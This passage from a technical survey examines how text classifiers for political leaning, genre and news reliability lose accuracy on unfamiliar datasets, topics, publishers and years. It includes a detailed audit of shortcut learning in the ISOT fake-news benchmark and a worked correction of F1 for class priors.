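Volf and Simko also tested nine classifiers that other people had published, most of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Five of these have a centre class, and the best of the five is a DeBERTa model trained on the news dataset Article bias prediction. It scored 65 on that dataset, 54 on another set of news articles and 15 on the 11-word GPT-4 statements. It also scored 75 on the dataset Webis news bias 20, but about half of its articles are also in Article bias prediction.

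The reverse transfer failed too. A DistilBERT model (a smaller, faster version of BERT) trained on those short GPT-4 statements scored 82 on them but between 16 and 18 on five of the seven news datasets. When three classes are the same size, a classifier that gives every text the same label scores 17, so the model had evidently put nearly every article in those five datasets in the same class.

A third model, trained on the longer GPT-4 statements, scored 99 on its own dataset and 81 on the other GPT-4 dataset, but only 43 to 53 on podcasts and news articles written by journalists.

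### An encoder adapted to political news

POLITICS did better than the other encoders on unfamiliar datasets. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built it by continuing RoBERTa's pre-training on political news that 11 US outlets published between 2000 and 2021. The balanced version of their collection, BIGNEWSBLN, has 2.3 million articles.

They first grouped articles about the same story. Then they picked an article a from, say, a left-leaning outlet, an article p on the same story from another left-leaning outlet, and an article n on the same story from a right-leaning one. Training minimises

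max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + δ, 0)

where d is the distance between the vectors of two articles and δ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once n is farther from a than p is, by at least δ. Because all three articles cover the same event, the encoder can't separate them by topic and has to use the way each outlet reports it.

With the first loss alone, the model could simply learn to recognise the outlet from its standard phrases. To discourage this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues added a second loss of the same form, in which n comes from the same outlet as a but covers a different story. They also kept BERT's task of predicting hidden words, and hid names and emotionally loaded words more often than others.

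In the tests by Volf and Simko, most of POLITICS's advantage over RoBERTa seems to come from learning how the two sides write, rather than from overlap between its training data and the test data. Some overlap is possible, because POLITICS was trained with outlet ratings taken partly from AllSides, and BIGNEWSBLN is one of the 12 datasets. But in the leave-one-out tests it also beat RoBERTa by 14.5 points on tweets and by 20.7 on podcast descriptions, where neither the texts nor the labels come from news outlets. Its average lead over the five datasets that aren't news was 8.1 points, nearly as much as the 9.2 points on news.

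### Training on all datasets but one

For the leave-one-out tests, Volf and Simko dropped the two smaller of the three overlapping datasets, leaving ten. With up to 2,000 training texts from each dataset, RoBERTa scored 79.7 on the datasets it was trained on and 52.1 on the one left out, while POLITICS scored 83.2 and 60.8. They then raised the limit to 10,000 texts per dataset and tuned the training settings, which brought POLITICS to 84.9 and 64.1. DeBERTa large, a bigger encoder, scored only 75.4 on the datasets it was trained on but 66.2 on the one left out, the highest left-out score of all.

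These scores on unfamiliar data are clearly better than those in the leave-one-in tests. One reason is that the training data was more varied, but the training sets were also about nine times as large.

The scores also overstate how well the classifiers would do on a new kind of text. Volf and Simko saved several versions of each classifier during training and kept the one that did best on up to 1,000 labelled texts from the left-out dataset. Someone with a new kind of text has no such labels, and anyone who had a thousand of them would do better to train on them. In the run that left out the longer GPT-4 statements, DeBERTa large scored 96.2 on those statements but only 62.3 on the datasets it was trained on, compared with 73 to 81 in the other nine runs. The selected version probably came from early in training and happened to suit the GPT-4 statements.

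A fairer way to measure the drop in performance is to compare scores on the same dataset with and without that dataset in the training data. Volf and Simko later trained DeBERTa large on all ten datasets with the same settings, which makes this comparison possible.

| Dataset | Type of text, average words | In training | Left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With a centre class** | | | | |
| CommonCrawl news articles | news, 516 | 88.9 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
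| GPT-4 political bias | statements, 11 | 86.9 | 46.0 | 40.9 |
| BIGNEWSBLN | news, 557 | 88.6 | 52.0 | 36.6 |
| Article bias prediction | news, 1,084 | 89.0 | 64.3 | 24.7 |
| Qbias | news, 66 | 57.9 | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| **Left and right only** | | | | |
| Media political stance | news, 618 | 93.1 | 77.9 | 15.2 |
| Political tweets | tweets, 18 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 10.8 |
| Party platforms | statements, 60 | 85.6 | 75.0 | 10.6 |
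| Political podcasts | descriptions, 101 | 99.8 | 91.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 political ideologies | statements, 62 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 3.4 |

An unfamiliar genre was probably not the main problem. The tweets and podcast descriptions were each the only dataset of their kind, yet they lost only about ten points. All five news datasets lost at least 15, even though the other four news datasets stayed in training each time.

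The presence of a centre class matches the losses much better. The average loss was 32 points for the five datasets that have one and 10 for the other five. The label "centre" may not transfer well between datasets. In BIGNEWSBLN, for instance, a centre article is one from USA Today, the Associated Press or The Hill. A classifier can learn to recognise the style of those three outlets without learning what makes an article politically neutral, and that is of little use on a dataset with other centre outlets. Some of the loss on news may therefore come from losing a shortcut that had inflated the scores when the dataset was included in training. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they didn't check whether their classifiers recognise outlets.

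DeBERTa large scored only 57.9 on Qbias even when Qbias was in its training data, so most of its errors there are not caused by transfer. The texts average 66 words, which may be too little evidence to classify them.

The datasets also cover different years, and no test separated the effect of date from the other differences. The leave-one-out scores therefore show that a political-leaning classifier performs much worse on a new dataset, but not how much of the drop is due to genre. *ALHD* (2025), a benchmark for detecting AI-written Arabic text, has a design that would help isolate the effect of genre. It includes two sources each of news, reviews and social media posts. One set of tests leaves out a single source, so the classifier has still trained on the same genre, and another leaves out both sources of a genre. The difference between the two drops in performance is a reasonable estimate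 of the effect of changing genre.

### Is the text political at all?

A leaning classifier assigns a political leaning even to non-political texts, so Volf and Simko also trained classifiers to decide whether a text is mainly about politics. They combined 28 datasets and again left out one at a time. BERT's F1 fell only from 97.6 to 93.3, and RoBERTa, DeBERTa and POLITICS each lost about five points.

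This task plausibly transfers better because a tweet and a long article about an election share words such as "senate" and "vote", while left-leaning and right-leaning texts about the same election may differ only in what they criticise. The test was also fairly easy. Many of the non-political texts are recipes, film reviews or restaurant reviews, which few real uses require a classifier to distinguish from speeches in Congress. Separating political news from business or crime news would be harder.

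One low score in these tests came from wrong labels in the test data. Volf and Simko had marked every text in the CommonCrawl news articles dataset as political because the dataset came with labels for political leaning. The best published classifier for the task labeled only 33% of the texts as political, and when Volf and Simko read texts from the rest, most weren't about politics. A sudden drop on a new dataset can mean that the labels are wrong, and reading a few dozen of the supposed errors is a quick way to find out.

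### Leaving out a topic

Some classifiers predict a text's genre, such as news report, review or instructions. In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) tested whether these classifiers still work when the topic changes.

They combined six genres (opinion pieces, instructions, news reports, personal diaries, encyclopedia articles and product reviews) and used a separate model to score every text for each of 25 topics. For sport, for example, they trained one classifier on the texts from each genre that scored lowest for sport and another on those that scored highest. Both training sets had the same number of texts per genre. They tested both classifiers on the same sport texts, then repeated this for the other topics. Every input was a window of 1,000 characters from a random place in the text, so differences in length couldn't affect the results.

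| Training texts per genre | Encoder | F1, trained on the topic | F1, trained off the topic | F1, off the topic plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | RoBERTa large | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| 30 | BERT large | 79.5 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| 1,000 | RoBERTa large | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | BERT large | 85.1 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

Scores fell by 25 to 30 points on a new topic when the training sets were small, and by 16 when they were large. (The 16 is from the paper's table, but its text says around 20.) These are extreme cases, because the training texts were the ones furthest from the topic. Each genre also came from a single source, such as Amazon for reviews, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the source rather than the genre. Roussinov and Sharoff removed all numbers and punctuation to make the source harder to recognise.

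The last column shows their remedy. Using only the off-topic training texts, they trained a small text generator for each genre to turn ten keywords into a document. They then gave the generators keywords from texts on the new topic to produce examples in each genre, such as a sport review or a sport news report. The method needs texts on the new topic but no labels for them. The gains disappeared when they shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, so the improvement came from the generated examples of each genre.

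On average, though, the gains made up for only a tenth to a quarter of the loss. On one topic, F1 rose from 57.6 to 73.0, while other topics gained nothing and a few got worse. The method worked badly where a topic hardly occurs outside one genre. Legal topics, for instance, appeared mostly in news reports, and the generators wrote poor legal texts in the other genres.

Roussinov and Sharoff also tested ChatGPT in spring 2023. They showed it five examples of each of two genres and asked which genre another text belonged to. It was right in 83% of cases when the examples were on the same topic and 42% when they were on other topics, while people were right in 88%. With only 72 test cases, 42% is not distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the result shows little about current models.

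### Leaving out a publisher, a topic or a year

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces misinfo-general, the most thorough attribute holdout for news. The collection was built from 4.2 million articles by 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. The task is to tell reliable articles from unreliable ones, and each article gets its publisher's rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. To make publishers harder to recognise, Verhoeven and colleagues removed duplicates and masked web addresses and publishers' mentions of themselves.

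The experiments varied six attributes: the year, the news event, the topic, the publisher, the publisher's political leaning and the type of misinformation. For each attribute, DeBERTa V3 was trained with most of its weights frozen. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. MCC depends less than F1 on how common each class is.

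| Left out of training | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on left-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| All other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
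| "Questionable source" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

COVID-19 did not lower scores despite its new vocabulary, apparently because established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else. Scores fell by about 0.10 on unfamiliar publishers, slightly less than on unfamiliar years. Leaving a whole kind of publisher out of training lowered scores much more, by up to 0.37 for right-leaning publishers.

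Part of that 0.37 may come from a change in the share of reliable articles. F1 for the reliable class fell from 0.95 to 0.60 at the same time. A classifier that labels every article reliable would get an F1 of 0.95 if about 90% of the articles were reliable, and 0.60 if 43% were. Unreliable articles are therefore probably far more common among the right-leaning publishers than in the training set, and such a change can affect MCC somewhat. Still, a classifier with an MCC of 0.19 is close to useless.

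The number of publishers in the training set mattered more than the number of articles. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the publisher test but trained on only the most prolific publisher in each category. This still left hundreds of thousands of articles, but the loss on unfamiliar publishers rose from 0.10 to about 0.5. Many fake-news datasets take all their real articles from one or two outlets, so they resemble this version of the test.

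Because of its labels, the benchmark measures how well a classifier recognises an unreliable publisher's writing, which is related to spotting false stories but not the same thing. Unreliable publishers also print plenty of ordinary news. When Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles sampled across all types of publisher, they judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible.

Detectors of AI-written text show a similar pattern. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), RoBERTa trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers in one collection also recognised answers from five other language models there, with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.976. DeBERTa, trained on the same collection, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a second collection, whichever model had written the answers. These are two different encoders, but the results suggest that changing the source of the text harms detection more than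 changing the model that wrote it.

### Large generative models

Prompting a large generative model to label texts without fine-tuning avoids the mismatch between training examples and new texts, because there are no training examples, but the labels aren't necessarily accurate. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 50 on AllSides leaning labels when prompted and 72 after fine-tuning. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, also found that fine-tuned models often beat prompted ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters. But fine-tuned models have an advantage when the test texts come from the same dataset as the training texts, because they can learn patterns specific to that dataset as well as the task.

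The advantage of trained classifiers over language models given only a few examples shrinks when the source changes. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) describes fake-news detectors trained on celebrity stories and tested on two other collections. The detectors got noticeably worse, and the language models declined less.

Verhoeven and colleagues made a similar comparison on misinfo-general, and the result depended on the model. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an MCC of 0.25, well below the fine-tuned DeBERTa's 0.33 even on unfamiliar years. On a smaller sample, balanced across publishers and topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.46 and DeepSeek's reasoning model 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the fine-tuned classifier. Today's leading models are much stronger than these two and would probably score higher.

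However, the reasoning that these two models wrote out before answering often mentioned people and publishers quoted in the article, and how reliable they were. The models may have known the events and even the articles from their training. Such knowledge helps a user who wants correct labels, but it may also make the results better than they would be for new publishers and events.

In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 13 encoders and generative models on speeches in the German parliament and statements from an official voting guide. They estimated the political leaning of 33 newspapers by averaging over each newspaper's political articles, and compared the estimates with ratings by 1,148 people on a scale from −1 to 1.

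| Model | F1 on speeches and statements | Average error on newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa large (German) | 0.84 | 0.197 |
| EuroBERT 610M | 0.79 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B (generative) | 0.75 | 0.185 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (generative) | 0.69 | 0.209 |

Scores on familiar text did not predict scores on newspapers well. EuroBERT 610M came third of the 13 models on speeches and statements but last on newspapers, while Llama 3.2 1B tied for last on speeches and statements but did nearly as well as DeBERTa on newspapers. Gemma had the smallest error on newspapers, but its lead over DeBERTa was only 0.012 on 33 newspapers, too little to show that generative models transfer better. The paper's headline error of 0.172 is lower because Schneider and colleagues adjusted the parties' positions to fit these same newspapers.

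Schneider and colleagues also tested the three best models on tweets by members of parliament. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% for short tweets and above 80% for tweets of at least 50 words. Since the genre was the same, the difference suggests that short tweets often contain too little evidence. The style also wasn't entirely new to the models, because the researchers had used Llama 3.1 to rewrite the training texts in five styles, including that of a social media post.

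### Training on mixed genres

Collecting training texts from several genres is a more common way to add variety than rewriting them. The best evidence for it comes from a related task, deciding whether two texts have the same author. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4, a generative model with 31 billion parameters, on forum posts, reviews and stories from a German fan-fiction site. The same people often wrote in all three genres, which rules out many of the differences between separate datasets.

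Gemma reached an F1 of 0.89 on pairs of reviews when trained on reviews, and about 0.2 less when trained on stories or forum posts. Training on a mixture gave the best results on five of the seven test sets. On pairs of one story and one forum post, for example, it beat training on the same kind of pair, although the mixture was smaller (30,000 pairs against 32,580). The variety of the mixture must have made the difference there.

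Kiefer and colleagues then made every text 500 words long and cut every training set to 3,640 pairs. Reviews were still the easiest genre, so their shorter length hadn't been the reason. But every method did worse on pairs of texts from two different genres, and Gemma lost its clear lead. Training on a mixture of genres apparently helps a large model only when there is enough training data.

The same approach works well enough to be useful for topic labels. *Global Crises and National Policies* (2026) took an XLM-RoBERTa classifier that sorts passages of party manifestos into 56 policy categories and trained it further on 10,561 tweets and 1,119 news articles. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.58, which the paper describes as competitive with the original classifier's results on manifestos. That score isn't high, but with 56 categories there are many ways to mislabel a text.

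Political scientists labelled those news articles by hand, which is expensive. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a large language model labels a sample of texts from the target genre, here speeches from 28 European parliaments. An encoder trained on those labels then classifies all 8 million speeches. The encoder therefore trains on the genre it will classify, but it also learns the large model's mistakes, so someone still has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

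## Audits of what a high score on a news benchmark measures

Classifiers can score 99% on fake-news benchmarks whose articles come from very few publishers, as long as the test articles come from those same publishers. A few researchers have audited such benchmarks to find out what the scores measure. They mostly use ordinary classifiers and change the data or the test, for example by hiding the articles' text and checking whether the score drops.

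### When the publisher determines the label

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia, the network could use this shortcut to predict reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia.

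Publishers can play the same role in news. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* describes each article as a pair (s, c), where c is the content that bears on whether the story is true and s is the publisher's style, including phrasing, formatting and editorial habits. Suppose all the real articles in a dataset come from publisher A and all the fake ones from publisher B.

| | Publisher A | Publisher B |
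|---|---|---|
| True story | in the dataset, labelled real | absent |
| False story | absent | in the dataset, labelled fake |

One possible rule uses only s and labels everything from publisher A real. Another uses only c and labels every true story real. Both rules give the same label to every article in the dataset, so they have the same training loss under any loss function. They disagree only about false stories from A and true stories from B, which the dataset doesn't contain.

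When all the true articles in a dataset come from one group of publishers and all the false ones from another, a classifier can label them correctly by recognizing either truth or publisher style. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because the data can't determine which rule is intended. Adding more articles of the same two kinds or using a larger network doesn't help. A random test set doesn't help either, because it also lacks false articles from the first group and true articles from the second. Training tends to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn, and a publisher's style is much easier to learn than whether a story is true.

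A dataset that labels articles by publisher counts true stories from unreliable websites as fake. A classifier that judged every story correctly would therefore often score lower than one that only recognised the publisher. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a Daily Mail report that the failed Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. They consider the article reliable, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the newspaper has a low rating for factual reporting.

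### Memorising websites

Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately RoBERTa could classify news articles by recognising the websites they came from. They used NELA, a collection of articles taken directly from news sites, each labelled with its site's reliability rating. They first split the articles at random into training and test sets, as most researchers do. In a second test, they kept the random split but shuffled the ratings among the sites, so that a site's label was unrelated to its reliability. In a third, they restored the real ratings and placed all of a site's articles in either the training set or the test set. Guessing would score 50% in each test.

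| Input to RoBERTa | Random split | Random split, shuffled ratings | Unfamiliar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 85.2% | 74.4% | 70.4% |
| Title and article | 96.9% | 95.0% | 80.4% |

With shuffled ratings, RoBERTa could do well only by recognising each site and remembering its label, and it still reached 95.0%. Its score of 96.9% with the real ratings is therefore little evidence that it learned anything more, although the shuffled result doesn't prove that it relied on memorising sites there too.

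RoBERTa's average of 80.4% on unfamiliar sites is well above guessing, so some of what it learned carries over. Unreliable sites probably resemble one another. RoBERTa did best on sites whose articles were close, in its own vectors, to those of training sites with the same label. Results ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five different divisions of the sites, so a single source split can give a score that is misleadingly high or low.

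Zhou and colleagues also recommend running a very simple model on any new dataset. On FakeNewsNet, a collection based on fact-checking sites, a model that only weighed the words in the title reached about 78% accuracy, compared with 81% for BERT given the whole article. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", so classifiers trained on FakeNewsNet can apparently learn largely that celebrity gossip is often false.

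*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) reports similar problems in three collections of tweets. Many posts about the same event were nearly identical and had the same label, and merging several data sources had created a correlation between source and label.

### Taking ISOT apart

In the most detailed audit, Yuvraj Verma examined ISOT, which combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma mainly used linear classifiers, which give each word and pair of neighbouring words in an article a fixed weight for or against "fake" and add up the weights. Such a classifier can't follow an argument or check a claim, so if it scores 99%, the benchmark must be easy for reasons that have little to do with whether the articles are true.

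| What the linear classifier had to work with | F1 |
|---|---|
| The subject field alone, without any text | 1.000 |
| Title and text, uncleaned | 0.994 |
| Title and text, cleaned | 0.981 |
| Cleaned text without the 100 strongest words | 0.960 |
| Cleaned text without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.926 |
| Cleaned text, but only 543 training articles | 0.933 |
| Cleaned titles alone | 0.927 |

The perfect score in the first row comes from a metadata-only baseline, a classifier trained on everything except the text. Each ISOT article has a subject field, which is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news", for fake ones. A classifier given this field can therefore separate real articles from fake ones without using the text.

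ISOT also contains thousands of duplicates. With a random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) appear word for word in the training set. When Verma removed both the duplicates and the agency name "Reuters", F1 fell by only 1.2 points. Verma removed only exact duplicates, so lightly rewritten copies may remain.

To test whether a few telltale words explained the high score, Verma deleted the words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier. The first words deleted included "said", "video", "image", "getty" and several days of the week. Reuters reports attribute statements and name the day, while the fake articles often include embedded videos and photo credits. After the 1,000 strongest words were removed, F1 was still 0.926. The difference in style runs through the whole text, so removing words can't eliminate it.

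The small-sample baseline, trained on 2% of the training articles, reached 95% of the full score. This is suspicious because deciding whether a news story is true normally takes evidence from outside the text. The result alone doesn't prove that the benchmark is faulty, since some legitimate tasks are easy, such as telling sports reports from recipes.

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) examined ISOT independently in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. A classifier that used only the collection's 40 most frequent words reached a macro-F1 of 91.8%, and one that used only the publication date reached 87.7%, against about 50% for guessing. They didn't remove "Reuters", which may well be one of the 40 words. The date is predictive because ISOT's real and fake articles are distributed differently over time. Verma counted 2,926 fake articles dated outside the range of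 the real ones.

### Three ways to split the same collection

Verma next tested whether the style that remains after cleaning is still useful when the test articles change. The random split put 70% of the articles in the training set, 10% in a validation set used to choose the best version of the model, and 20% in the test set. The chronological split used the same proportions, with the latest articles in the test set, and covered only the period with both real and fake articles.

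In the topic split, the training articles were Reuters politics stories and the fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test articles were Reuters world news and the fake articles filed under "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". The validation articles came from the training topics, because a developer facing a new topic normally has no labelled articles on it.

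Verma ran DistilBERT and the best of four linear classifiers on all three splits. This linear classifier is slightly better than the one in the previous table. Best-threshold F1 is the highest F1 that any threshold could give on the model's scores.

| Split (share of fakes in the test set) | Model | Validation F1 | Test F1 | Best-threshold F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (46.1%) | Linear | 0.9924 | 0.9905 | 0.9918 | 0.9995 |
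| | DistilBERT | 0.9992 | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |
| Chronological (11.3%) | Linear | 0.9684 | 0.9774 | 0.9809 | 0.9964 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.9956 | 0.9922 | 0.9946 | 0.9999 |
| Topic (11.9%) | Linear | 0.9928 | 0.8067 | 0.8887 | 0.9475 |
| | DistilBERT | 0.9995 | 0.2592 | 0.8023 | 0.8711 |

DistilBERT outperformed the other model on the random split but did much worse than it on the topic split, where its F1 fell to 0.259. The chronological split barely lowered scores. Most of ISOT dates from 2016 and 2017, and Reuters's style changed little in that time, so later articles still contain the cues the models had learned. A chronological split is often a more realistic test, but on ISOT it doesn't reveal the shortcut. On misinfo-general, however, testing on unfamiliar years clearly lowered scores.

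The most worrying number in the table is DistilBERT's validation F1 on the topic split. It was 0.9995, higher than on the random split, so a developer would have had good reason to release the model. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds and the problem persisted, with validation F1 averaging 0.9999 and test F1 averaging 0.26. The validation articles were new to DistilBERT, but they had the same topics and style as the training articles.

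To avoid this, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend a split that holds out whatever will be new when people use the model. Their examples come from medicine, where 600 brain recordings from 30 patients count as only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new patients. By the same reasoning, ISOT's 21,417 real articles count as a single case if the classifier is meant for new publishers.

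### How much of the collapse comes from the class prior

F1 falls on the topic split partly because the share of fakes is lower, at 11.9% instead of 46.1%, and partly because the classifier's error rates are higher. One can separate the two effects by working out those error rates and recalculating F1 with the share of fakes set back to 46.1%.

Let π be the class prior, P the precision, R the recall, and F the false positive rate, which is the share of real articles that the classifier flags as fake. Out of all test articles, a share πR are fakes that it catches and a share (1 − π)F are real articles that it flags by mistake. Precision is therefore

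P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

and solving for F gives

F = R × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

On the topic split, the linear model had a precision of 0.7011 and a recall of 0.9498:

F = 0.9498 × 0.119/0.881 × 0.2989/0.7011 ≈ 0.055

So it flagged about 5.5% of the real articles. With the same F and R but the old prior of 0.461, precision and F1 would be

P = 0.461 × 0.9498 / (0.461 × 0.9498 + 0.539 × 0.055) ≈ 0.937

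F1 = 2 × 0.937 × 0.9498 / (0.937 + 0.9498) ≈ 0.943

Verma got nearly the same result by discarding real articles at random until fakes made up 46.1% of the test set. Averaged over 20 such draws, the prior-matched F1 was 0.9427. This close agreement is expected, because Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, derived an equivalent formula and found that it matched repeated resampling on credit card fraud data.

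On the topic split, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.1489 and a recall of 0.9992. The same steps give a false positive rate of about 77% and an F1 of 0.689 at the old prior, compared with Verma's 0.6886. That is only slightly better than flagging every article as fake, which would give an F1 of 0.63 at that prior.

| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, topic split at the old prior | 0.943 | 0.689 |
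| F1, topic split as it is | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Loss from higher error rates | 4.8 points | 31.1 points |
| Loss from the new prior | 13.6 points | 42.9 points |

By this count, the lower share of fakes accounts for about three quarters of the linear model's loss and somewhat more than half of DistilBERT's. But the result depends on whether the change in that share or the change in error rate is counted first. On the random split, the linear model flagged only 24 of 4,186 real articles, or 0.6%. If the share of fakes had dropped to 11.9% with that error rate unchanged, F1 would have fallen by less than two points, and for DistilBERT by about 0.1. The chronological split confirms this, because its share of fakes is just as low and F1 hardly moved. A low share of fakes reduces F1 sharply only when the classifier also flags many real articles, so most of the 42.9 points wouldn't have been lost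 without the higher error rate.

The error rates in turn depend on both the threshold and how well the model separates the classes. DistilBERT's ROC-AUC on the topic split was still 0.965. The model gave most real articles high scores, but it scored the fake ones even higher. With the best threshold, F1 would have been 0.802 instead of 0.259, and at the old prior it would have been at least that high. Of the 31.1 points, at least 11 come from a badly placed threshold and at most 20 from worse ranking. Finding the best threshold requires labelled articles on the new topic, though, so the classifier would still have failed in use.

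Verma attributes the fall in average precision (from 1.000 to 0.871 for DistilBERT and from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the linear model) entirely to loss of discrimination, arguing that the measure needs no threshold and isn't affected by the prior. The prior does affect average precision, which falls as the positive class gets rarer.

The formula from Siblini and colleagues bounds the error. It converts a precision of 0.871 at the new prior to 0.977 at the old one, and averaging over articles with different precision values can only lower that result. DistilBERT therefore lost between 2 and 13 points of average precision through its ranking, and the linear model lost between 1 and 5. The comparison between the two models is sound because both ranked the same test articles. All five DistilBERT runs scored below the linear model, and the best of the five scored 0.923.

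### What the topic split changed

Verma concludes that DistilBERT learned the publishers' style more closely than the linear model did, and that this hurt its performance when the style changed. The errors suggest that DistilBERT learned something narrower, perhaps the way Reuters writes about politics, and labelled nearly everything else fake. It caught nearly all the fake articles in the test set but wrongly flagged about 7,500 of the 9,700 real ones. Those real articles came from Reuters, as did the real articles in the training set, so a classifier that had learned Reuters style in general should have recognized them as real.

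The experiment can't settle this because the split changed several things at once. The subject labels reflect where and when an article was collected as well as its topic. ISOT also doesn't record which websites the fake articles came from, so some fake articles in the test set may come from websites missing from the training set.

Verma also argues that a more powerful model exploits a shortcut more efficiently, but one small transformer and a handful of linear models are weak evidence for a general trend. The transformer, DistilBERT, has about 66 million weights, and Verma trained it with standard settings without trying to improve them. In Volf and Simko's tests of political leaning, by contrast, the largest encoder did best on unfamiliar datasets. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that pre-training alone doesn't protect a classifier from shortcuts, and that a random split can favour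 the model that will do worse in use.

### From ISOT to LIAR

Verma also trained the models on all 38,826 cleaned ISOT articles and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, which journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Verma counted the ratings from "pants on fire" to "barely true" as fake and the rest as real. ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear model and 0.569 for DistilBERT. With this many statements, 0.569 is probably not just chance, but it is too low to be useful in practice. All the models were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement real, which is right 56% of the time.

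This is a large fall from 0.99, but its cause is unclear because the source, length, genre and task all changed. ISOT articles average 415 tokens, while LIAR statements average 18. LIAR is also hard for any classifier. Thibault and colleagues list it among the datasets in which more than a quarter of the claims may be impossible to check even with a web search, often because the text doesn't make clear who or what it refers to.

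Two other results suggest that length isn't the whole explanation. A linear classifier trained on ISOT's titles had an F1 of 0.927 on other ISOT titles, so even very short texts from this collection contain the cues. Haroon's classifier, trained on ISOT, was no better than guessing on WELFake, which consists of full articles. Cutting the ISOT test articles to 18 tokens and running the original classifiers on them would be a cleaner test. If the classifiers still did well, the source, genre or task would have to explain most of the failure on LIAR.

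### Other collections

ISOT is an extreme case, so its numbers don't apply directly to other benchmarks, but shortcuts of some kind are common. Thibault and colleagues looked for words that predict the label too well in collections of claims and of longer texts, and flagged 12 collections. In seven of the 19 collections with usable dates, the date also predicted the label too well. The word check uses only the 40 most frequent words, so it would miss a style that is spread over the whole text.

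Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested more directly for shortcuts in 16 misinformation datasets. To test for a sentiment shortcut, for example, they could train a classifier mostly on negative fake items and positive real ones, then test it on the opposite pairing. They compared the result with that of a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen items. This method applies the idea behind the reversed test set for text length to sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording is.

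The results varied widely across datasets. When the link with sentiment changed, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news, but only from 90.0% to 85.0% on articles checked by PolitiFact. On a few datasets, changing the link with style raised accuracy. Some of the test sets seem tiny, judging by scores that are exact multiples of five, so small differences mean little. Wan and colleagues kept DeBERTa's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top, and full fine-tuning might give different results.

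## Tests on text from later years

A feature that helps identify fake articles in one year may be useless a few years later. Even sound evidence, such as the name of a minister who has since left office, may stop being useful. To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses this way, researchers train it on text from one period and test it on text from each later period.

### A grid of training and test years

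The scores form a grid like this one, which uses invented numbers.

| Trained on | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2019 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 86 | 80 | 76 | 82 |
| 2019 | | 85 | 79 | 85 |
| 2020 | | | 83 | 88 |
| 2021 | | | | 90 |

Each row shows one classifier's temporal deterioration, the accuracy it loses on later text without retraining. The 2018 classifier drops from 86 on 2018 texts to 76 on 2020 texts. Each column compares classifiers on the same texts and shows the temporal adaptation gain, the accuracy added by retraining on more recent text. On 2021 texts, the 2018 classifier scores 82 and the 2020 classifier scores 88, a gain of six points.

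If M(i, j) is the score of a classifier trained on year i and tested on year j, then

deterioration from year j to year k = M(i, j) − M(i, k)

adaptation gain on year k = M(i′, k) − M(i, k), where i′ is more recent than i

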